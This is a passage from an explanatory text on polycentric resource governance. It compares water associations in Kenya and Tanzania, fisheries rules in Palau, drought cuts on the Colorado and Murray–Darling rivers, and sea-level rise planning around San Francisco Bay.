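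The state's water board and several Tanzanian and international NGOs wanted a forum for the entire catchment, which covers 6,650 square kilometres and 15 rivers. They began planning in 2005 and inaugurated four associations in early 2011, each for part of the catchment. They knew about the existing bodies from an earlier survey, but they designed a new structure in the office and then held elections to fill it. They also formed new river committees, which included some members of the old ones.

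Few water users accepted the result. In March 2011 two leaders of one association ordered farmers to leave the Boloti wetland and told all water users there to register and pay a membership fee. The villagers, who had formed their own group to protect the wetland a year earlier, replied that they had never heard of the association or its elections. The dispute went to the police, who advised the parties to settle it out of court. None of the four associations managed to collect dues, so their leaders paid the running costs themselves. Two of the associations never began work, and the motorcycles that the associations had received went unused because there was no fuel.

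The Mount Kenya water reform changed the formal rules but had little other effect. It left the older river committees in place but bypassed the bodies that people already obeyed.

### Chiefs and states in Palau

Outside authorities displaced local ones more thoroughly in the Northern Reef fishery that Carlisle studied in Palau. Village chiefs had governed the fishery through traditional orders called *bul*, and villagers reported violators. The 1981 constitution gave the reefs to 16 states, which share the power to regulate fishing with the national government. NGOs later supplied many of the ideas for new rules. *Multi-level governance for large marine commons* describes a similar shift in Palau's national network of marine protected areas, through which the national government and NGOs gained influence over local decisions while trying to protect reefs on a larger ecological scale.

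The new authorities could not enforce their laws. Conservation officers in the two northern states had no power to issue citations until mid-2014, and more than two years later one officer could not recall anyone issuing one. In 2015 both states banned catching six grouper species for three years, but local people told Carlisle and Gruby in 2017 that fishers were still catching them. Meanwhile, the older restraints weakened. One elderly resident would once have reported a neighbour for breaking a *bul*, but felt no duty to report violations of a government fishing law.

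Carlisle and Gruby call this "crowding-out", meaning that outside rules weaken people's own motivation to follow shared norms. They cite experiments in which modest enforcement of outside rules did more harm than good because people began to think only of themselves. There are other possible causes in Palau, where motorboats, freezers and demand from tourists made heavy fishing easier and more profitable over the same decades.

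### Does reform from outside crowd out local authority?

Cases from Tanzania and Palau support a serious objection to polycentric reform. The objection is that when donors and governments add new decision centres in the name of local participation, these displace the local authority that made cooperation possible.

Carlisle and Gruby suggest, as a partial answer, that the outcome depends on who held power before the reform. If a central government did, the reform gives local users a larger say and may encourage them to cooperate, but if villages did, the same reform takes some of their power away. They offer this as a hypothesis, but Kenya and Tanzania fit it fairly well.

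| | Likii, Kenya | Kikuletwa, Tanzania | Northern Reef, Palau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority before the reform | A failing central bureaucracy, with separate community groups | River committees that users had created | Village chiefs |
| Who started the reform | A foreign-funded research programme and a flower farmer, then parliament | The state's water board and NGOs | The makers of the constitution, later NGOs |
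| Who paid | Swiss aid at first, then water users | The board and its partners at first, while users refused to pay later | Governments with little money for patrols, and NGOs |
| Who lost authority or access | Small irrigators outside the community projects | River committees, which the reform bypassed | Chiefs and villages |

Outside organisations supported all three reforms, so outside money does not explain the difference. It mattered more whether the new body did a job that nobody else was doing. The Likii had no body to divide the whole river before 2001, so the association took on a new job, and its locks gave it physical control over the water. Tanzania's associations claimed authority over people who already had committees, and offered them little in return for their dues. In Palau the states took over a task that chiefs had been performing but lacked the means to do it. Size probably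 mattered too, because the Kikuletwa catchment is about 38 times as large as the Likii's.

The objection applies at least partly to Kenya. The government had long tolerated small farmers who took river water without a permit. The reform made these farmers offenders and gave their largest competitors a say in everyone's permits.

*Does Polycentricity Fit?* (Acton, Gruby and Nakachi, 2021), a study of a large marine protected area, found that the fit between new bodies and local society can improve or worsen over time, and that enough time and money, clear communication and socially skilled people in key posts may help. But it is probably easier to begin with the bodies that people already trust. Tanzania's water board could have helped the existing committees extend their reach along whole rivers, and then required a minimum flow downstream on each river. The board would have needed good water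 measurements, but it would not have had to persuade villagers to obey an association they had never heard of.

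## The Colorado and the Murray–Darling, two drying rivers under different rules

The river associations on Mount Kenya dealt with farmers, flower companies and one national agency. On the Colorado in the United States and the Murray–Darling in Australia, the parties are states with their own legislatures, courts and water laws. Since about 2000, both rivers have carried much less water than people had planned for.

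On the Colorado, seven states have to agree to most changes, although the federal government controls the largest dams. In Australia, the federal government took over setting limits on water use and adopted binding ones in 2012. If veto points are the main obstacle to adaptation, Australia should have cut its water use sooner and more reliably than the United States.

### More promises than water

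Western American states allot water by prior appropriation, which gives the first claim to whoever used the water first. In the early 1920s the slower-growing states feared that California would claim most of the Colorado this way. The Colorado River Compact of 1922 therefore split the river between an Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and a Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada), with 7.5 million acre-feet a year for each. A 1944 treaty allotted Mexico another 1.5 million.

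The negotiators overestimated the river's flow. According to the Department of the Interior's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* (2026), they assumed an average annual inflow of about 18 million acre-feet, based on the years 1906 to 1921. From 2000 to 2024 the average was 12.9 million.

| Million acre-feet per year | Promised | Used, 2020–2024 |
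|---|---|---|
| Upper Basin | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Lower Basin | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Mexico | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Evaporation | – | 1.4 |
| Total | 16.5 | 13.1 |
| Average inflow, 2000–2024 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Gap | 3.6 | 0.2 |

Promised water exceeds the Colorado's average inflow by 3.6 million acre-feet a year, even before evaporation, which nobody's share covers. Use has exceeded inflow by far less, mainly because the Upper Basin takes only about half of its share. But the river is still shrinking. Brad Udall and Jonathan Overpeck report in the Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) that the natural flow at Lees Ferry, near the boundary between the basins, averaged 10.3 million acre-feet over the last seven years, 32% below the 20th-century average. In *The Colorado River Basin Is Running Out of Water*, Gardner (2026) lists thinner snowpack, higher evaporation and the excessive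 promises among the causes of the shortage.

The states disagree about who must absorb the loss, and no court has settled the dispute. Under the Compact, the Upper Basin may not deplete the flow at the boundary below 75 million acre-feet in any ten-year period. Lower Basin states read this as a duty to deliver that much water. Upper Basin states reply that the climate, not their own use, has depleted the river, and that many of their farmers already run short of water in dry years because they have no large reservoir upstream.

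### Agreements under threat, 2007 to 2023

The interior secretary has real power over water use only in the Lower Basin, where the secretary controls deliveries from Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam. Lake Powell, upstream behind Glen Canyon Dam, feeds Lake Mead. In 2005, with both lakes low, the secretary told the states to agree on rules for shortages, or the federal government would write them.

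The resulting 2007 guidelines tied releases from Lake Powell to the levels of both Lake Powell and Lake Mead. As Lake Mead fell, deliveries to Arizona and Nevada were to be cut in steps, by 333,000 acre-feet a year at first and by up to 500,000. Users could also leave saved water in Lake Mead and draw on it later.

These cuts were too small. The drought contingency plans of 2019 added further cuts, included California for the first time, and raised the maximum combined cut for the three states to 1.1 million acre-feet. The states missed a federal deadline at the end of January but signed in March. Arizona could not sign until its legislature approved. The Imperial Irrigation District, the largest single user of the river, refused to take part without money for the Salton Sea, a shrinking lake fed by runoff from its farms. The others went ahead without it only because the Metropolitan Water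 District, which supplies cities in southern California, took on Imperial's share of the cuts.

The first mandatory shortage under these rules came in 2022, more than 20 years into the drought. That June the federal government gave the states 60 days to find another 2 to 4 million acre-feet in savings and threatened to act alone if they didn't. The states produced no plan, and the government did not impose one. In May 2023 the Lower Basin states offered to save 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026, and the federal government agreed to pay about $1.2 billion for 2.3 million of it, or roughly $520 per acre-foot.

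### What the federal government decided in 2026

The 2007 guidelines and the 2019 plans both expire at the end of 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, the Interior Department's dam and water agency, formally began work on replacing them in June 2023, according to its *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*. The government gave the states until 11 November 2025 to agree on an outline and until 14 February 2026 to agree on the details, but they missed both deadlines.

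The winter of 2025–26 left the lowest snowpack on record. In the spring, the federal government planned to hold back 1.48 million acre-feet in Lake Powell and release water from Flaming Gorge, an upstream reservoir (KSL, *Feds to release Flaming Gorge water to support Lake Powell*). In June, it announced it would impose a ten-year plan if the states stayed deadlocked (Myskow (2026), *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*). The states remained deadlocked, and on 21 August the interior secretary signed a ten-year framework along with rules for 2027 and 2028.

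The Bureau of Reclamation's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) gives the cuts for each state, on the assumption that the three Lower Basin states carry out their own agreement to share them:

| State | Legal share (acre-feet per year) | Cut in 2027 and in 2028 | Cut as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2,800,000 | 760,000 | 27% |
| California | 4,400,000 | 440,000 | 10% |
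| Nevada | 300,000 | 50,000 | 17% |
| Lower Basin | 7,500,000 | 1,250,000 | 17% |

The Lower Basin states are also to save at least 700,000 acre-feet over the two years. The four Upper Basin states face no mandatory cuts (Quintero, 2026, *Interior sets 1.25M-acre-foot Colorado River cut for Lower Basin*).

The government imposed less than these figures suggest. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026) explains that the cuts and extra savings follow the Lower Basin's own proposal. They are also measured from legal shares, which exceed actual use. A cut of 1.25 million acre-feet leaves the Lower Basin 6.25 million, and the extra savings lower that to 5.9 million. The Lower Basin used an average of 6.5 million a year between 2020 and 2024, so the real reduction is about 0.6 million. This reduction would balance the river if inflow returned to its average since 2000,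 but at the flows of the last seven years it would leave a deficit of more than a million acre-feet a year.

The longer framework is harsher, allowing Lower Basin shortages of up to 3 million acre-feet a year but providing only for voluntary savings of up to 200,000 acre-feet in the Upper Basin. Holland & Hart's *Interior Releases Colorado River ROD and Inaugural Guidelines* (2026) notes that the final decision dropped a further 600,000 acre-feet of cuts that the environmental study had attributed to Mexico. The United States and Mexico have since replaced their own expiring agreements.

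Nevada sued over the new rules, and Arizona joined the suit in October, arguing that the plan would devastate its economy (Myskow 2026, *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government’s Plan for the Colorado River*). In November the federal government asked for more time to respond (Klepp 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*). Doug Kenney, chair of the Colorado River Research Group, wrote in December that the system for adapting the river's rules had "collapsed", with judges taking over from negotiators.

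Lake Powell and Lake Mead both fell to record lows in August. At the end of September, Lake Powell stood at 3,518 feet above sea level, 28 feet above the lowest level at which Glen Canyon Dam can generate electricity, according to Trapnell's *Shrinking Lake Powell and Lake Mead Water Levels Spark New Record* (2026). Hydropower output in the Southwest from April to August was 28% below its ten-year average. Storms in October and November raised Lake Powell by about 23 feet and added about 1.3 million acre-feet of water, but Lake Mead could lose its gains by March, according to federal forecasts reported in Focal News' *Colorado River Floods Lift Lake Powell 23 Feet* (2026).

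### Cities and farmers who used less

Some water users adapted much faster than the states negotiated. Las Vegas and its suburbs treat their indoor wastewater and return it to Lake Mead, so it does not count against Nevada's share. Most of the remaining use is outdoors, and the regional water authority pays owners to replace their lawns with desert plants. Southern Nevada consumed about 188,000 acre-feet in 2023, far less than in 2002, despite gaining roughly 750,000 residents. Nevada could therefore meet its new cut of 50,000 acre-feet without using less than it did in 2023.

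Farms use most of the river's water, so the largest savings came from paying irrigators. In 2023 the Gila River Indian Community in Arizona agreed to leave up to 125,000 acre-feet a year in Lake Mead for $50 million a year, or $400 per acre-foot. In 2024 the Imperial Irrigation District agreed to save up to 700,000 acre-feet by the end of 2026, partly by paying farmers to stop watering fodder crops for part of the summer. Mandatory cuts, paid conservation and a wet winter helped reduce the Lower Basin's water use to about 5.8 million acre-feet in 2023, the lowest in about 40 years.

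This is large-scale adaptive action, and its volume is well measured, but much of it depended on federal money, and consumption rose again in 2024. Neither a city nor an irrigation district can decide how the two basins should divide a smaller river.

Agreements between the United States and Mexico also led to restoration in the dried-out Colorado delta, where workers sent water to chosen sites and planted a quarter of a million trees. By December 2025 they had restored 559 hectares, according to the Colorado River Research Group, and birds and beavers had returned.

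### How veto points delay cuts

A state will accept a deal only if it expects to do at least as well as it would without one. Many deals meet this condition when the supply is growing. On a shrinking river, every deal takes water from somebody, so a state that expects to keep its water if talks fail has little reason to sign.

Agreement is harder with more parties. If each of seven states had a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others, all seven would accept it only 48% of the time (0.9<sup>7</sup>). But the Colorado states bargain largely as two blocs, and the states within each bloc have often agreed, so the number of states has mattered less than what each bloc expects to happen without a deal.

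In 2007 and 2019 the states were mainly deciding on cuts within the Lower Basin, where the secretary could plausibly impose worse ones. By 2026 the main dispute was whether the Upper Basin should take cuts too. The secretary has no comparable control over the many farms and towns there that draw on the river and its tributaries, so a federal plan threatened those states much less, and they could hold out and rely on their reading of the Compact. Every state had also learned from the 60-day demand of 2022 that the government might not carry out a threat.

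Lake Powell and Lake Mead together can store several years of the Colorado's flow, which let the states put off decisions for two decades while they drew the lakes down. Each year of delay left less water in storage for the next dry winter, so the cuts had to become larger and more sudden.

One argument for unanimity is that agreed cuts last. No state sued over the 2007 guidelines or the 2019 plans, whereas two states are suing over the 2026 rules. Another is that a veto protects a small state like Nevada from a deal that its larger neighbours design at its expense. Both are good arguments, but they support requiring unanimity on how to divide the cuts more than on whether to make any. If all shares shrank automatically with the river's flow, small states would still be protected, and states would lose most of what they gain by stalling.

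### Australia's shares, markets and limits

The Murray–Darling Basin covers more than a million square kilometres in four states and the Australian Capital Territory, and it contains nearly 40% of the country's agriculture, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *A Tale of Two Countries*. For most of the 20th century its politics resembled the Colorado's. A 1914 agreement gave each of the governments along the Murray a veto. In 1995 ministers agreed to cap how much water people took from the basin's rivers, but the cap only stopped withdrawals from growing.

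An irrigator in the Murray–Darling typically holds an entitlement, which is a share of whatever water is available. Each season the state announces what percentage of their entitlements irrigators may use. In a drought, all holders of the same class of entitlement lose the same proportion, whereas under prior appropriation on the Colorado, the newest users can lose everything before the oldest lose anything.

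Irrigators can sell their entitlements permanently or sell one season's water. During the Millennium Drought (about 1997 to 2009), many rice growers left their fields unplanted and sold water to growers of fruit and grapes, whose trees and vines would otherwise have died. Researchers at CSIRO, the national science agency, estimated that irrigators' water use fell by about two-thirds, while the value of their production, adjusted for prices, fell by only about a fifth. This is strong evidence that irrigators adapted, with a good economic result. But they did so before the federal government set any limits, so the result should be credited to the states' system of shares and the water market.

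In 2007, with the drought at its worst, the federal parliament passed the Water Act. The Act set up the Murray–Darling Basin Authority to write a Basin Plan with limits on extraction, which a federal minister would adopt. It also set up a separate office to hold water for the environment. Victoria refused to hand over powers until 2008, when it secured A$1 billion for irrigation works. Australia's shift to central limits therefore also depended on paying a state that could block it.

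The Authority's first proposal, published in 2010, would have reduced annual extraction by at least 3,000 gigalitres (a gigalitre is a billion litres, or about 811 acre-feet). Irrigators burned copies of the proposal at a meeting in the farming town of Griffith. The Basin Plan of 2012 set a smaller cut of 2,750 gigalitres, or 20%, which would lower the annual limit from 13,623 to 10,873 gigalitres.

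The government acquired this water by buying entitlements from willing sellers (buybacks) and by paying for more efficient channels and farm equipment in return for part of the water saved. Buybacks were much cheaper per litre, but many rural towns opposed them because they feared that local farms would close.

| Murray–Darling recovery | Gigalitres per year |
|---|---|
| Target in the 2012 Plan | 2,750 |
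| Reduction for the northern rivers, 2018 | −70 |
| Credit for works meant to achieve the same for nature with less water, 2018 | −605 |
| Remaining target | 2,075 |
| Recovered by 2023 | about 2,100 |
| Additional environmental water due by 2024 | 450 |
| Recovered towards the additional 450 by 2023 | about 26 |

The total recovered by 2023 slightly exceeded the main target, but the total included surpluses in some valleys that could not offset shortfalls in others. Even so, the government had permanently moved about 15% of the basin's former water use to the environment. The Colorado has had no comparable permanent shift, because the cuts for 2027 and 2028 last only two years and many of the earlier savings came from temporary purchases.

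### Resistance and weak enforcement

Opposition slowed the Australian programme after the early purchases. In 2015 parliament limited buybacks to 1,500 gigalitres. The Senate blocked the reduction for the northern rivers in February 2018. New South Wales and Victoria then threatened to abandon the Plan, and parliament allowed the reduction three months later. States were also slow to build the works behind the credit of 605 gigalitres. In 2023 the Authority estimated that the works would fall 190 to 315 gigalitres short by the 2024 deadline.

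Bret Walker, a commissioner appointed by South Australia to investigate the Plan, concluded in 2019 that the Authority had set the target unlawfully, let political pressure override the science and ignored climate change projections. The Authority rejected these findings. By Walker's account, a central body had settled on a figure that the most reluctant states would accept, as negotiators on the Colorado do.

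Enforcement of the limits also depended on the states. In 2017 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation aired evidence that large cotton growers in northern New South Wales were taking water illegally, and an inquiry for the state government found that the state's enforcement was ineffectual and its metering poor. The limits take effect through plans that each state writes and the federal minister accredits. These were due in 2019, but New South Wales, the largest water user, had none of its 20 plans accredited until 2022. Until then, the federal inspector-general of water compliance, a post created in 2021, could not fully enforce the new limits there.

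Enforcement remains contentious. In June 2026 an independent audit found failures in New South Wales water management, according to NBN News' *Independent audit finds flaws in NSW water management* (2026), but farmers in the state's north-west saw it as proof of over-regulation.

The physical results are mixed. Federal officials can now send water to wetlands in dry years, sometimes with landholders' help, as at Tuppal Creek in New South Wales. But more than a million fish died in the Darling at Menindee in the summer of 2018–19, and millions more in 2023. Experts blamed drought and heat as well as upstream extraction for the 2018–19 deaths, so those deaths are not a simple test of the Plan. A policy brief from the Australian National University, written in response to the 2017–2020 drought, concluded that Australia's water reforms were failing to deliver what governments had promised.

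In late 2023 parliament removed the limit on buybacks, extended the deadline for the states' works to the end of 2026, and gave the government until the end of 2027 to recover the additional 450 gigalitres. Victoria refused to join the agreement behind these changes. Buybacks resumed on a larger scale in 2024.

The Authority's first full review of the Basin Plan was due in 2026. It covers, among other things, whether the limits suit a changing climate, since the 2012 figures are based on past rainfall and river flows. An independent review of the Water Act is running alongside it and published an interim report on 5 November 2026, with the final report due in February (New England Times' *Basin review names urgent reforms* (2026)). The Murray Darling Conservation Alliance, a campaign group, welcomed the interim report's call for stronger accountability for states and water users.

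### Why two rivers cannot settle the argument

Some experts want the United States to copy Australia. An opinion article in The Colorado Sun (2026) proposed creating a Colorado River Basin Authority of seven experts and giving federal payments to states that completed the reform on time. Garrick (2021) was more wary in *Australia's water woes offer a preview for Arizona*, warning that decisions made in a crisis can destroy trust and undo decades of progress.

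Each side of the argument can claim support from the two rivers:

| | Colorado | Murray–Darling |
|---|---|---|
| Change of rules | Agreements in 2007 and 2019, then federal rules after missed deadlines | Federal limits five years after the Water Act, later relaxed |
| Adaptive action | Large savings by cities and paid irrigators, many of them temporary | About 2,100 gigalitres recovered permanently, and drought trading before the Plan |
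| Physical result | Record-low reservoirs in 2026 | More water for some wetlands, but mass fish deaths |
| Main political weakness | The Upper Basin can hold out | States can delay, bargain and enforce weakly |

Australia permanently recovered more water, which is one point in favour of central limits, but the rivers differ in too many other ways to credit the form of governance alone. Australian irrigators already held tradable shares that shrank with the supply. The federal government also committed about A$13 billion to the reform, so irrigators who sold their water were paid for it. Many Murray–Darling farmers grow annual crops such as rice and cotton, which they can skip for a year, while the Colorado also supplies large cities that can't shut down in a drought. The Colorado's huge reservoirs made delay easier, and its treaty with Mexico and the senior rights of many tribes complicate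 any new division.

A severe drought frightened Australia's states into giving up powers to the federal government, and the same drought might have produced some cuts even without a central plan. Heavy rain in 2010 also refilled the Murray–Darling's dams before the limits took effect, while the Colorado had no comparable recovery. Neither river is purely centralized or purely polycentric, since the US interior secretary has strong powers in the Colorado's Lower Basin and Australian states still issue and police most water rights.

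Comparing the Colorado's Upper and Lower Basins removes some of these differences, because both face the same drought and are under the same Compact and federal government. The Lower Basin, where one official controls deliveries, has had mandatory cuts since 2022, while the Upper Basin, where nobody has that power, has had none. This supports the argument about veto points better than the comparison with Australia does, although the Upper Basin's smaller water use and lack of storage give it a reason to resist cuts regardless of how decisions are made.

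## Sea-level rise in San Francisco Bay

Fifty-one cities and counties border San Francisco Bay, far more governments than the states that share the Colorado or the Murray–Darling. Each decides what people may build on its own shore, but a wall that keeps the rising Bay out of one town can push the water into another.

### Who decides on the shoreline

Cities and counties control land use, so they have the most say over whether a stretch of shore gets a wall, a restored marsh or new houses. But special districts run many of the parks and flood channels at the water's edge, the state transport agency Caltrans runs the highways, and federal bodies such as the Army Corps of Engineers also take part.

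The San Francisco Bay Conservation and Development Commission (BCDC), a state agency, covers the whole shoreline but has long had narrow powers. According to the Ocean Protection Council (2025), a state body that funds coastal projects, BCDC's permit power over sea-level rise extends only to Bay fill and public access along the shore. Before a 2023 law, it could not review cities' land-use plans.

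Some neighbours work together anyway, and SPUR's *Governing Adaptation* (2025), an article from a Bay Area policy group, describes several partnerships. In Hayward, the city government, two park districts and a mosquito control district formed a joint agency in 1970, which has restored more than 3,150 acres of shoreline. However, such an agency can use only the powers its weakest member holds. In San Mateo County, the legislature created a special district called OneShoreline in 2019. It draws on property taxes and leads shoreline planning for five cities. Oakland and Alameda work with the Port of Oakland, Caltrans and community groups under a non-binding agreement. Their committee's own report recommended turning the committee into a special district or giving its job to the county's flood control district.

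### How one town's wall floods another

At high tide, water spreads over marshes and low fields, which store it and slow it down. A seawall keeps water off this land and reflects the incoming tide, so the water can rise higher elsewhere in the Bay. The extra flooding is an externality, like the smog that drifted into Pasadena.

Hummel, Griffin and colleagues (2021), in *Economic evaluation of sea-level rise adaptation strongly influenced by hydrodynamic feedbacks*, estimated this effect in dollars. They used a computer model of the Bay's tides and divided the shoreline into 30 segments, each 5 to 75 kilometres long. They modelled sea levels 50, 100, 150 and 200 centimetres above that of January 2010, running the model at each level once with today's shoreline and 30 more times with an infinitely high wall around a single segment. Each run calculated the depth of flooding on land at high tide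 during the strongest tides of the month. They estimated repair costs from these depths and a federal inventory of buildings, then compared the costs with each wall to those with today's shoreline at the same sea level.

The largest spillover came from the Santa Clara Valley, at the southern end of the Bay. With 200 centimetres of sea-level rise, a wall there added $723 million to the damage from a single flood in the rest of the South Bay. Walling off the valley also exposed up to 5,900 more people elsewhere to flooding.

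Most walls still benefited the region as a whole. A wall around Belmont–Redwood, a densely built segment, prevented between $1.4 billion and $6.1 billion of damage behind it, depending on the sea level. Even after subtracting the harm to neighbouring segments, the net benefit to the Bay was more than $1 billion. The exceptions included walls around two wide, flat valleys that can hold a lot of floodwater. With 200 centimetres of sea-level rise, a wall around Napa–Sonoma raised total damage across the Bay by $293 million, and one around Mowry, in the South Bay, raised it by $194 million.

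These results suggest that the region needs a say over some segments of the shore much more than others. The region could leave much of the shore to local governments if towns that gained from a wall compensated the towns it harmed. But in the flat valleys, a wall would cost other towns more than it saved the towns it protected, so no fair agreement would include one.

A wall that reduces a neighbour's flooding can also make it worse once the sea rises further. Foster City, in the Belmont–Redwood segment, has its own levee, but at 50 centimetres of sea-level rise, water gets in behind it through a channel in the neighbouring San Mateo segment. A wall around San Mateo would keep Foster City dry at that level and would still help at 100 centimetres. At 150 centimetres, the same wall would push an extra 1.1 million cubic metres of water into Foster City's segment. Neighbours who made an agreement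 today would therefore have to renegotiate it later.

Highway 37, which runs along the Napa–Sonoma shore, shows how an agency could choose badly by counting only its own costs. Caltrans could raise the road on a levee for about $650 million or build a causeway that lets the tide through for $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. If the levee acted like the wall in the model, five or six floods with 200 centimetres of sea-level rise would do enough extra damage to cancel the saving. Those floods may be a long way off, because 200 centimetres is a high estimate. Hummel and colleagues cite a likely range of 30 to 104 centimetres by 2100.

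If Napa–Sonoma stayed open to the water with 200 centimetres of sea-level rise, 2,670 people there would be in the flooded area, while 2,810 people elsewhere would escape flooding. Those flooded would be somewhat more likely to be Black, Indigenous or people of colour (64%, against 56%). The plan could therefore be hard to defend to Napa–Sonoma residents, even if it looks cost-effective.

The model leaves out storms, roads, farmland and the cost of the walls, and it counts only one flood and today's buildings. Real cities will also build many smaller walls at the same time. The dollar figures are therefore rough, but they show that the spillovers can be large enough to change which projects are worth building.

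### An ecology of games

The Bay's governments discuss sea-level rise in committees, planning groups and permit reviews. The political scientists Mark Lubell, Ramiro Berardo and their colleagues study these forums as an "ecology of games", a phrase from a 1958 article by Norton Long. Each forum is a game in which participants bargain over a shared issue. Their net benefit is what they gain from the forum minus the resources they spend taking part.

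Many organisations take part in several forums at once, and a decision in one forum can change the payoffs in another. If a conservation forum decides to restore a marsh, for example, a nearby flood-control forum has less land for a levee, and its members face a harder negotiation. Researchers call this an institutional externality. *The Origins of Conflict in Polycentric Governance Systems* (2019) uses surveys from three places to examine why people see some forums as cooperation that benefits everyone and others as contests in which one side's gain is another's loss.

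In *Institutional externalities and actor performance in polycentric governance systems*, Mewhirter, Lubell and Berardo (2018) studied whether the effects that water forums have on one another help or hurt participants. They surveyed forum participants in Tampa Bay, Florida, and the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta, just inland from San Francisco Bay. Participants rated how strongly forums affected one another and how well they achieved their own goals in each. In the Delta, participants did worse on average in forums that were more strongly affected by another forum, while in Tampa Bay these effects made no difference on average.

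In both places, participants who did badly in the forum where the effect began tended to do worse in the linked forum too, while those who did well suffered less. This weakens one argument for having many forums, that people who lose in one can try again in another. The evidence is not conclusive, because participants rated their own performance in both forums, and a pessimist might rate both low.

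Taking part in forums also takes time and money. Lubell, Mewhirter and colleagues (2017), in *Transaction Costs and the Perceived Effectiveness of Complex Institutional Systems*, studied why people consider some water forums more effective than others. Research of this kind generally finds that people rate a forum highly when its benefits outweigh what they put into it, and that those who put in more tend to rate it higher. But greater investment could be either a cause or a result of higher ratings, since people probably give more time to forums they already believe in.

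### Agreement on the danger but not on the remedy

The most detailed evidence on cooperation around the Bay comes from a survey in the summer of 2018. For *The Governance of Sea Level Rise in the San Francisco Bay Area*, Lubell, Vantaggiato and Bostic (2019) contacted more than 3,000 people, most of whom worked on sea-level rise for an organisation. They received 722 replies (a 22% response rate) from people at 385 organisations. People with a strong interest in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

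Most respondents saw at least fairly high agreement about the risks, but most also saw little agreement about what to do. By far the most common barrier to cooperation was the lack of an overall plan, followed by weak political leadership and shortages of money and public support. Few respondents blamed a lack of scientific information. People around the Bay had apparently learned enough about the danger, but they had not used that knowledge to make joint decisions.

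Cooperation was also easier when less was at stake. Respondents often shared information or planned with other organisations, but much less often signed formal agreements, shared staff or carried out projects together. They saw less conflict in programmes that gathered and spread information than in those that had to choose what to build.

Respondents wanted a regional plan but disliked the idea of a new regional authority and were lukewarm about having an existing agency carry out the plan. Lubell and colleagues call this a "catch-22" because somebody has to carry out a plan for the whole Bay.

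Few respondents worked on the Bay as a whole. Of the 624 who said which of the 30 shoreline segments they worked on, 452 named seven or fewer. More respondents worked on segments with more residents (a correlation of 0.62), and slightly fewer on segments where more of the land would flood (−0.26 for 12 inches of sea-level rise). This makes sense if the aim is to protect people, but Hummel and colleagues found some of the largest shifts of floodwater in the thinly populated north, where a wall around Montezuma Slough pushed almost 30 million cubic metres into the area next to it.

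Large organisations do much to sustain cooperation on sea-level rise. *Sea-Level Rise Adaptation and Collaboration in Polycentric Governance* compares 878 survey responses from the Bay Area with 152 from the Charleston area in South Carolina and 153 from Hampton Roads in Virginia. In all three regions, a core of organisations with ample capacity drove cooperation by setting up planning forums and taking part in many of them.

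Vantaggiato and Lubell (2024), in *Governing Sea Level Rise in a Polycentric System*, similarly conclude that polycentric systems can solve coordination problems when leaders emerge who make it easier for others to find information and work together. But they find that such systems struggle with inequality and redistribution. That is a serious weakness in the Bay, because dealing fairly with the spillovers from sea walls would probably require some towns to pay others.

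### Centralise or decentralise?

Centralisation should make it easier to coordinate decisions across the Bay, but it leaves cities less free to suit local conditions. Lubell and Robbins (2021), in *Adapting to Sea‐Level Rise*, mapped the links between Bay Area organisations and policies in five periods from 1991 to 2016, as the region began to address sea-level rise. A central group of organisations dominated at first, but the network became more decentralised over time.

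In this study, "centralised" means that a few organisations had many of the links, not that one of them could command the rest. *Nascent policy subsystems in polycentric governance networks* adds that the 2018 network was growing out of older coalitions of environmental advocates, which may explain why a small group was so prominent early on.

The network data show how the system grew, but not which structure protects people better. Decentralisation may be a good sign that more cities had begun to take the problem seriously. It also meant more organisations had to work together on any regional plan, and the survey two years later found that people still lacked one.

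Research on flood defences gives some support to local choice. UC Santa Cruz's *Coastal flooding in the Bay Area* (2025) reports computer simulations in which no single strategy could protect every community. The best defence in the simulations combined walls with wetlands and other natural features, in a mix suited to each place. A regional authority would therefore have little reason to impose one design, but it could still check how the local designs affect one another.

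### A regional plan with weak enforcement

In 2023 the state legislature gave more power to an existing agency, the San Francisco Bay Conservation and Development Commission (BCDC), an option that survey respondents had been lukewarm about. Senate Bill 272 requires the 51 cities and counties on the Bay to submit shoreline adaptation plans by 1 January 2034. BCDC writes the guidelines for these plans and can approve or reject each one. It adopted the guidelines on 5 December 2024 as part of its Regional Shoreline Adaptation Plan.

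BCDC's *Local Sea Level Rise Plans* explains that each local plan must assess what is vulnerable to flooding, set land-use policies and list projects. Plans must also meet common minimum standards, including one for which amounts of sea-level rise to consider. This should make it easier to compare plans and notice when they conflict.

The arrangement resembles California's 2014 groundwater law, but without the threat of probation and state fees. BCDC says that local governments must follow its guidelines. SPUR calls them non-binding and notes that BCDC cannot directly enforce the law beyond certifying plans, and the San Mateo Daily Journal wrote that enforcement "will be left to Mother Nature". A city has to follow the guidelines to get its plan approved, but BCDC has little power over one that submits nothing or later ignores its own plan.

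Brechwald (2026), in *Regional Shoreline Adaptation Plan*, counted the local plans for BCDC in January 2026, and Chausson (2026) updated the count in May in a presentation of the same name:

| | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans formally begun | 5 | 7 |
| Required cities and counties taking part | 8 of 51 | 10 of 51 |
| Cities and counties planning formally or informally | 44 of 51 | 46 of 51 |
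| State grants that cover more than one jurisdiction | 44% | 60% |

By the middle of the year, BCDC's list also included Tiburon, bringing the total to eight plans covering 11 of the 51 cities and counties. All eight had only begun. The City of Emeryville's *East Bay Crescent Subregional Shoreline Adaptation Plan* announces the formal start of another. Local governments had therefore begun at least nine plans by late 2026, more than seven years before the deadline.

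BCDC encourages neighbours to plan together but allows a city to submit its own plan. San Mateo's and Foster City's flood defences affect each other, but by mid-2026 San Mateo had begun its own plan and Foster City was not on the list of cities that had started one. BCDC will have to find any conflicts between neighbours' plans when it reviews them, which will be difficult if neighbours submit them years apart.

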